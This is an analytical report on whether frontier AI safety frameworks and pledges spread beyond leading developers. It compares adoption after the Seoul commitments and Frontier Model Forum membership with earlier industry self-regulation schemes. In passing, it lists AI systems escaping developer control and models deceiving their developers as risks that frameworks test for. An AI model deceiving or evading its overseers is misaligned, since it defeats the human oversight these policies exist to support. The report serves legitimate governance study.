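# Whether frontier AI safety practices spread from leading developers to other firms

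## The pledge, the industry body and the companies

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These risks are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025.

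A framework binds only the company that wrote it, so careful practice at three companies does little about the models that everyone else builds, unless it spreads. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could walk a novice through making a pathogen, and holds the model back. The public gains little if another developer releases a model with the same ability a few months later without testing for it. The public could even end up worse off. METR's staff worried in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the text that proposed such frameworks, that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones "move forward as fast as they can".

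Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one organisation to others through learning, imitation or pressure to adopt it. Two companies can also arrive at the same precaution independently, so similar documents do not prove that one took the idea from the other.

### What a framework contains

The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules, such as OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "novice" users, people with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The "then" is that OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model, and suitable security controls while it is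 still developing it. A higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. For such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. How strict these rules are depends largely on the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently", and OpenAI itself judges when they apply.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. These evaluations test whether the model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic, for instance, ran trials to see how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, and tested how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. Developers usually report such results in a model card or system card, a document published with the model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.

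METR found that several other elements recur across the frameworks, including security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a stated level.

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023 as a "responsible scaling policy". In its example, which was also about bioweapons, a developer whose model could help build them would need to prevent users from getting that help and have security strong enough to stop thieves from taking the weights. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to avoid developing further models with that ability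 until its security improved.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month and credited ARC Evals with the approach that inspired it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. For level 3, it promised not to deploy a model if expert red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, could show a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. This goes further than promising only to carry out red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would require a temporary pause in training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures.

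Both organisations wanted others to follow, but they expected it to happen in different ways. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which laboratories would compete to solve safety problems. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators could eventually draw on the tested ones. It did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. To address racing between developers, it also suggested an escape clause that might let a developer continue if the risks from its rivals' work were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

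In 2023, British officials asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which accompanied the request, listed possible measures. Because companies considering a framework had both Anthropic's example and a government request almost from the start, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

### The Seoul commitments

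On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. They turn the if-then idea into a promise that any developer could sign. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

Each signatory agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It should take advice on the thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It must assess whether its models have crossed a threshold and how close they are to doing so. It must also set out what it will do if a model crosses one, and may continue developing or deploying that model only if it judges that the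 remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is, on paper, a commitment to pause.

The companies had until the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, to each publish a safety framework showing how they had met these promises. They also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming for severe threats, protecting unreleased weights and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do.

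Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada; Mistral AI of France; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the twenty.

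The pledge's commitments are expressly voluntary. No inspector checks whether companies keep them, and they set no penalty for missing the deadline. The wording is also loose. Signatories agree to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges for itself whether that exception applies. Companies may change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

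The commitments are also limited to "frontier AI", which they define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore argue that it has nothing to assess. The wording doesn't make clear whether that would also excuse it from publishing a framework.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, one day before the announcement of the Seoul commitments, which all six members signed. According to the forum's *Our mission*, member fees fund its work and it does not lobby. It is a small organisation, with operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

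The membership seems to have stayed at six. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one representative from each of the same companies, and the announcements in the Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 2026, mention no later arrivals or departures. Late in 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes endorsements from officials at five members and none from Meta, but the missing endorsement is only weak evidence that Meta has left.

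The Forum promotes safety practices partly through work that anyone can use. It holds workshops and publishes guidance, including a November 2024 brief on the components of a framework, published three months before the Paris deadline. It also supports and now manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that its founding members and several philanthropic donors financed. One grant helped fund a 322-question test on practical problems in virology. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test, so a company that wants to evaluate its models for biological risk no longer has to write every test itself.

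In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information with one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. A developer outside the Forum can read the guidance but does not receive information shared under the agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* limits who can join. A candidate must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must already publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating their risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support. The capability requirement is lower than it sounds, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The safety requirements matter more here, because if members behave better than non-members,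 the Forum may have improved them or may have admitted companies that were already more careful.

The three companies with the oldest frameworks are now planning a separate body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards organisation, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had not said what powers it would have over a firm that broke its rules.

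### Originators, later adopters and laggards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the originators because they had frameworks before the Seoul commitments existed. Later adopters are companies that published a framework after Seoul, whether or not they belong to the Forum. Laggards are developers that are behind the originators in safety practices such as model testing, however strong their models are. A later adopter can stop being a laggard by catching up in practice, but it remains a later adopter.

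These groups don't match the Forum's membership. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are members but also later adopters, while companies such as xAI, G42 and Nvidia published frameworks without belonging to the Forum. Microsoft helped found the Forum and belonged to it for ten months before Seoul without publishing a framework, so membership alone did not produce one, though the Forum had not yet issued its guidance on what a framework should contain. Amazon and Meta are weaker evidence because they joined the Forum and signed the pledge within two days, so their later frameworks could be due to either, or to neither.

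### Signing, publishing, doing

A company can adopt a safety practice by signing a pledge, then publishing a framework, then doing what the framework requires, with each step harder for outsiders to see than the last.

Signing leaves a public record, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows when the pledge was announced and when officials added later names. But signing requires little of a company, and companies keep doing it. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten new principles for responsible development. A signature is good evidence that a company wants to be seen accepting a norm, but poor evidence of what happens in its laboratories.

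When a company publishes its framework, outsiders can check whether it contains thresholds, safeguards and a pause commitment, compare it with earlier frameworks and follow its revisions. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so one published under that legal duty is weaker evidence of voluntary imitation than one published before it. Even a detailed framework can be hard to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether the companies had kept them. Adoption is nominal when a company signs a pledge or publishes a framework without changing its conduct to match.

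Substantive adoption means carrying out the practice, so that it can affect what a company builds or releases. Outsiders have to judge this from indirect evidence. A system card may describe which dangerous-capability evaluations the developer ran and the results. Independent testers may confirm that they had access to the model before release, and anyone with an account can test some of the safeguards. Weight security and the internal use of unreleased models are much harder to observe.

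Some of the secrecy is deliberate and reasonable, since a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed sorting the results of biological tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts only and those that stay private. A company with a short system card may therefore still have run its tests, and even a detailed card does not show that a bad result would have stopped the release. As long as a company's models stay below its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether it would honour its commitment to pause. The most informative case would be one in which a test result led a company to act against its commercial interests, such as by delaying a launch or withholding a feature, but outsiders would recognise it only if the company or someone inside it disclosed the reason.

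## What earlier industry schemes suggest

Decades before any AI company published a safety framework, sociologists proposed reasons why companies in the same field adopt similar official policies, and why those policies may have little effect on daily work. Voluntary safety and environmental schemes in other industries have since let researchers measure what happens after companies sign up.

### Why companies come to resemble each other

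*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Each can spread a practice whether or not it works. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others whose approval an organisation needs. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

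Each pressure should produce a different pattern among AI developers. If governments are driving the spread of frameworks, companies are likely to publish them close to official deadlines, and more often where a law or a government customer requires one. If companies are imitating the originators, later frameworks should repeat the originators' wording and thresholds, including parts that suit the new company badly. If professional norms matter most, companies that hire safety staff from the originators, or use the same outside testers, are likely to run similar tests even where their documents differ.

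These explanations can all be true of one company. It might publish a framework because the Seoul deadline had arrived, and copy Anthropic's because it didn't know what else to write.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how an organisation can adopt a policy and carry on as before. An organisation gains legitimacy and resources by having the departments and procedures that society considers proper, even if they do nothing for its work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and following them strictly can be expensive. Organisations therefore "decouple" their formal structure from their daily work, keeping the structure but letting staff work as practical needs dictate.

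Close inspection would expose the mismatch, so these organisations keep inspection light and goals vague, and count activities rather than results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. Nobody has to lie, because insiders and outsiders assume that people are acting in good faith.

Decoupling is easier when outsiders struggle to judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect, with high school graduates, who are much harder to discredit. AI safety work seems more like schooling in this respect. A customer can see whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer would have noticed a dangerous ability.

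For AI, the theory predicts that companies' frameworks will look much more alike than their testing and release decisions. The theory would be wrong if companies with similar frameworks also tested their models to a similar depth and delayed or restricted releases when the results were bad.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is the most thoroughly measured case. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

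The codes left each company to set its own targets. One required continuing reductions in waste without specifying an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

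King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure alone was enough. They used emissions data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. They then scored every plant by how far it was above or below that estimate, and compared members with chemical firms that had not joined. The scheme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

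Members tended to be dirtier than non-members for their size and sector when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in annual improvement was modest, at about a ninth of a standard deviation, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

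After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined. If the Frontier Model Forum has a similar effect, comparing its members with other AI developers would understate its influence.

Because firms chose whether to join, the ones with the hardest pollution problems might have joined to get help. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias by finding reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a firm's New Jersey plant might make the firm more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons that have little to do with emissions there. The method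 assumes that improvements at one plant don't make it cheaper to clean up another.

The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average difference in pollution per employee in most of its calculations, but several others showed a 7–9% rise in air pollution. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found an average benefit.

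By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had nevertheless adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries had based programmes on it. Counting adopters would have made the programme look very successful.

The programme may well have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, their estimate was only 0.66 per 100, though this still favours the programme. One possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an accident is conspicuous and costly to the firm that has it, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. AI companies might likewise take more care over failures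 that would embarrass them than over risks that fall mainly on other people.

From 2005 the association required third-party certification, which added the outside checks that critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

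### Nuclear operators and ISO 14001

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. An operator that neglects safety therefore has to answer to its peers and may pay more for insurance.

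The standard study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They noted several differences between INPO and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program: INPO involved fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could punish those that fell short. INPO has twice given the Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the Commission ordered a shutdown.

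This evidence is weaker than the chemical studies in that it lacks a comparison group. Almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a scheme at the same time, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observed. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO, the regulator or the shock of the accident. The Seoul commitments pose a similar problem, since all the original signatories joined on the same day.

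ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and have a plan for correcting problems. Setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Facilities may instead audit themselves and declare that they comply, although ISO strongly encourages outside audits.

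In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared about 3,700 certified and uncertified facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. They accounted for each facility's past record and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification. They concluded that certification improved facilities' compliance with the law. Their second paper that year, *Covenants with weak swords*, covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

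Potoski and Prakash suggested that a respected certificate is worth paying for because it improves a facility's standing with regulators and customers, while audits stop facilities from claiming it without doing the work. They had no direct evidence for this explanation, and later research on the standard has produced mixed results. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, found grounds for encouraging certification among large American makers of transport equipment, but this may not hold for smaller firms. The facilities in the 2005 compliance study also had to meet a legal standard that the government enforced, whereas voluntary AI commitments often have no legal standard or government enforcement behind them.

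### What separated the schemes

Shared danger helps explain why industries create these schemes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident could harm other firms, and that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

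But shared danger does not explain why some schemes worked and others didn't, because chemical firms and nuclear operators both faced it. Relying on a common reputation also has a weakness, according to King and Lenox, because a trade association can protect that reputation by changing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. A common standard may even hide poor performers by making every member look equally responsible.

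Outside inspection has a better record, though it was not enough to make Responsible Care work. Under both INPO and ISO 14001, companies had something at stake in inspections, either a regulator's intervention or a certificate that customers and officials valued. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance. This is a reasonable hypothesis but not an established finding, because there are only three schemes to compare and different outcomes were measured in each.

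The Seoul commitments probably meet the condition of shared danger, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring suspicion and new rules on its rivals. But they provide neither outside inspection nor sanctions, and, like Responsible Care, they let each company set its own thresholds. The commitments alone therefore give little reason to expect substantive adoption, although laws or customers could push companies toward it.

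Unlike the chemical association, the Frontier Model Forum screens its applicants, which should keep out some companies that want membership only for their reputation. Punishing members is harder because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another, as King and Lenox noted of trade associations generally. The planned AI standards body may bring in outside auditors, but the later history of Responsible Care suggests that they will achieve little unless a bad audit has consequences for the company.

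Outsiders also need to know how companies perform. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions in a common format. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent measure of how much risk each developer creates, so researchers can't yet study AI developers in the same way.

### Whether AI is different

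A defender of the AI schemes could object that these precedents are a poor guide. Only a few companies build frontier models, so each can watch the others closely. The technology changes within months, so a detailed rule may soon be obsolete. Above all, chemical firms had long experience of making chemicals when they wrote their codes, while AI developers are still inventing the tests that their frameworks call for. A vague framework may therefore be an early attempt made in good faith by developers who do not yet know what to measure.

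The small number of companies is an advantage. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work, King and Lenox explained that one or two members of a small group may value the common good enough to contribute more than their share. INPO also had few members, but regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. AI developers compete for customers, and a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose them to a rival.

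The claim that companies are still learning is harder to judge from early documents, because a first draft and an empty promise can look the same. Meyer and Rowan noted that organisations sometimes deal with the gap between policy and practice by promising reform, so a company's later behaviour is better evidence than its assurance that its framework will improve. A company that is learning should replace vague thresholds with specific ones as its tests improve, and should keep its commitments when they become expensive. If the framework is mostly for show, the document may grow longer while testing remains limited, or the company may loosen a threshold as its models approach it.

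Responsible Care could once be defended in the same way. King and Lenox ended their 2000 paper with the hope that the programme was still developing, and pointed to its plans for outside verification. Those plans became compulsory certification, but later researchers found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

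## Who published a framework, and how members compare with non-members

A count of adopters shows which AI companies kept their promise to publish a framework by February 2025, the part of the Seoul commitments that outsiders can most easily check. As with Responsible Care, it can't show whether companies became more careful.

### The twenty signatories

In December 2025 METR listed twelve companies with frameworks, all of them signatories of the Seoul commitments. The other eight signatories had not published one. IBM and Samsung are borderline cases because they issued what METR calls "similar documents" in response to the pledge, but METR leaves them off its list. METR mentions no document from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

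*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, reports that the total was still twelve in September 2026. This is the most recent count, and the last column of the table is based on it.

| Signatory | Forum member | Framework | First published | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | September 2023 | Nine versions |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | December 2023 | Two versions |
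| Google (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | May 2024 | Four versions |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | February 2025 | No second labelled version |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | February 2025 | Two versions |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | February 2025 | Two versions |
| Naver | No | Yes | 2024 | Two versions |
| Magic | No | Yes | 2024 | No second labelled version |
| Cohere | No | Yes | February 2025 | No second labelled version |
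| G42 | No | Yes | February 2025 | No second labelled version |
| xAI | No | Yes | February 2025 (draft) | Five versions |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Early 2025 | No second labelled version |
| IBM | No | No | – | Related document only |
| Samsung Electronics | No | No | – | Related document only |
| Inflection AI | No | No | – | None |
| Mistral AI | No | No | – | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | – | None |
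| Zhipu | No | No | – | None |
| MiniMax | No | No | – | None |
| 01.AI | No | No | – | None |

Zhu built the list of versions from the companies' own pages and Internet Archive copies, and used other people's trackers only to find candidates. But Zhu tracked revisions to known frameworks, so the study could have missed a small company's first framework.

Zhipu may be the closest of the eight to publishing. By December 2025 it had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem is not specific to China. The other five are from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

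Some of the eight may have an unpublished framework. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to show regulators their full framework. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. A private framework could still guide a company's decisions, but it would not fulfil the Seoul commitments, which called for a public one.

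Forum members have also revised their frameworks more often. Five of the six members, all but Amazon, have issued at least one new labelled version, as have two of the six non-members that published frameworks, xAI and Naver. Amazon commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year, but a review does not have to produce a new text. Counting labelled versions also misses some changes, because Zhu found nine cases in which companies had replaced a file without giving it a new version number or web address. A new version can loosen a commitment or tighten it, so frequent revision is an ambiguous sign.

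### The rush before the Paris summit

By the end of 2024, more than fifteen months after Anthropic published the first framework, only four other companies had published one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before the Seoul commitments. Naver and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published theirs later in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2024 as the year of Naver's framework.

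Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI released frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and Nvidia published one around the same time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year. Nearly all of that growth came early in the year, since *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) already put the total at twelve in May. Zhu's total sixteen months later was also twelve.

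The deadline best explains when most companies published. Any company that wanted to copy Anthropic could have done so from September 2023, yet two thirds of the later adopters waited until the month their promise fell due. The companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and none of them has published since. Imitation alone would not easily produce this pattern. The deadline may have had less effect on whether companies published at all, because a company that already had a draft might have held it back for the summit, when governments and journalists would be paying attention.

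Even so, the originators' example shaped the pledge. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the companies at Seoul as promising to develop frameworks "drawing inspiration from" those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company that published only because of the deadline was therefore still following a model that its competitors had invented.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum does not seem to have made companies publish sooner. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all members, did not publish until February 2025, while Naver and Magic, both non-members, had published in 2024. The Forum's November 2024 brief came in time to help with the February frameworks, but non-members could read it too. The Forum introduced its series of technical reports on frameworks on 22 April 2025, after at least eleven of the twelve companies had published.

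Four companies signed late, on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. They offer a small test of whether signing leads a company to publish a framework. Magic already had a framework, so signing cannot have led it to write one. Nvidia published its framework at about the time it signed, and MiniMax and 01.AI have not published one. Signing therefore seems to have changed little for at least three of the four.

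### How the Midas Project graded the results

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. The nonprofit checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, and gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy.

Ten of the sixteen companies had missed at least one component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers, but it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

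*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives a finer breakdown of the tracker's results. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. These numbers match the table, where ten of the original sixteen companies have a framework and six do not. The six F grades therefore probably went to the six companies without a framework, and the four partial results to companies, such as Meta and xAI, whose frameworks left something out. This is an inference, because neither the Midas Project's announcement nor the ITU report lists all the companies in each group.

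The grades are one group's opinion, and a stricter or more lenient judge could have changed many of them. The count of missing components is more useful, because it shows how much a "yes" in the table can leave out. Four of the ten original signatories that published by the deadline had apparently not done everything they promised.

### Did membership make a difference?

All six Forum members published a framework, compared with six of the fourteen non-members. With so few firms, a gap this large could be due to chance, and a short calculation gives the probability of that.

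If membership had no bearing on publication and the twelve frameworks were spread at random among the twenty signatories, the chance that all six Forum members would have one would be about one in 42 (0.024). The first member would have a 12 in 20 chance of having a framework. If it had one, the second would have an 11 in 19 chance, and so on down to 7 in 15 for the sixth, and multiplying these six fractions gives the result. Researchers often treat anything below one in 20 as a sign that more than luck is involved.

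However, the calculation includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which devised the practice and so cannot be evidence that the Forum spread it to others. Of the other seventeen companies, nine published a framework, including all three remaining Forum members. If publishing were unrelated to membership, the chance of all three being among the nine would be 9/17 × 8/16 × 7/15 = 0.12, or about one in eight.

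Other reasonable choices also weaken the result. The table below shows the result with IBM and Samsung counted as publishers, and then for American companies only, since all six Forum members are American.

| Companies compared | Members that published | Non-members that published | Chance that every member would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty signatories | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 | 0.024 |
| Without the originators | 3 of 3 | 6 of 14 | 0.12 |
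| All twenty, with IBM and Samsung as publishers | 6 of 6 | 8 of 14 | 0.077 |
| Without the originators, with IBM and Samsung as publishers | 3 of 3 | 8 of 14 | 0.24 |
| American signatories only | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.18 |

The American comparison matters because nationality predicts which signatories published a framework nearly as well as membership does. Nine of the eleven American companies published one, compared with three of the nine others. American companies may have felt more pressure from customers, the press or one another. If so, the Forum would look effective merely because it has no foreign members.

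Without the originators, the whole case for the Forum depends on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If one of them had not published, the members' record would have been two out of three, which would not stand out much against the non-members' six out of fourteen. The calculation also treats the companies' decisions as independent, but they faced the same deadline and could watch each other prepare for it.

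The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that already publish guidelines for managing risk, which would complicate any comparison of members with non-members even in a larger sample. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, about nine months before they published their frameworks, so if the same rule applied then, something short of a full framework must have satisfied it. Still, a company that accepts such a rule is probably more comfortable with publishing than one that never applies to join.

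Showing that the Forum caused anything would require knowing what members such as Amazon would have done outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had more than 3,000 chemical plants to study when they addressed the same problem. A similar analysis is not possible with six companies, three of which had frameworks before the pledge existed. The publication record therefore does not show whether the Forum helped or made no difference.

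### The White House commitments

An earlier set of voluntary commitments allows a more detailed comparison of members with non-members. Seven companies made these eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated images and audio, and report publicly on what their models can do.

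In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

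The average score was 53.3%. Forum members averaged 74.4% and the ten other companies 40.7%, a difference of about ten indicators out of 30. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%, well above the highest-scoring non-member, IBM, at 53.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%.

If membership had no connection with the scores, the six members would take the top six places about once in 8,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The groups do differ, at least in what they disclosed, but the difference could have several causes.

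The companies that signed first may simply have been more committed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. However, the first group consists of the six companies that were Forum members by the end of 2024, plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average of the later signers, so signing early did not guarantee a good score. But one company can't separate the effect of early commitment from that of membership, especially one that had lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

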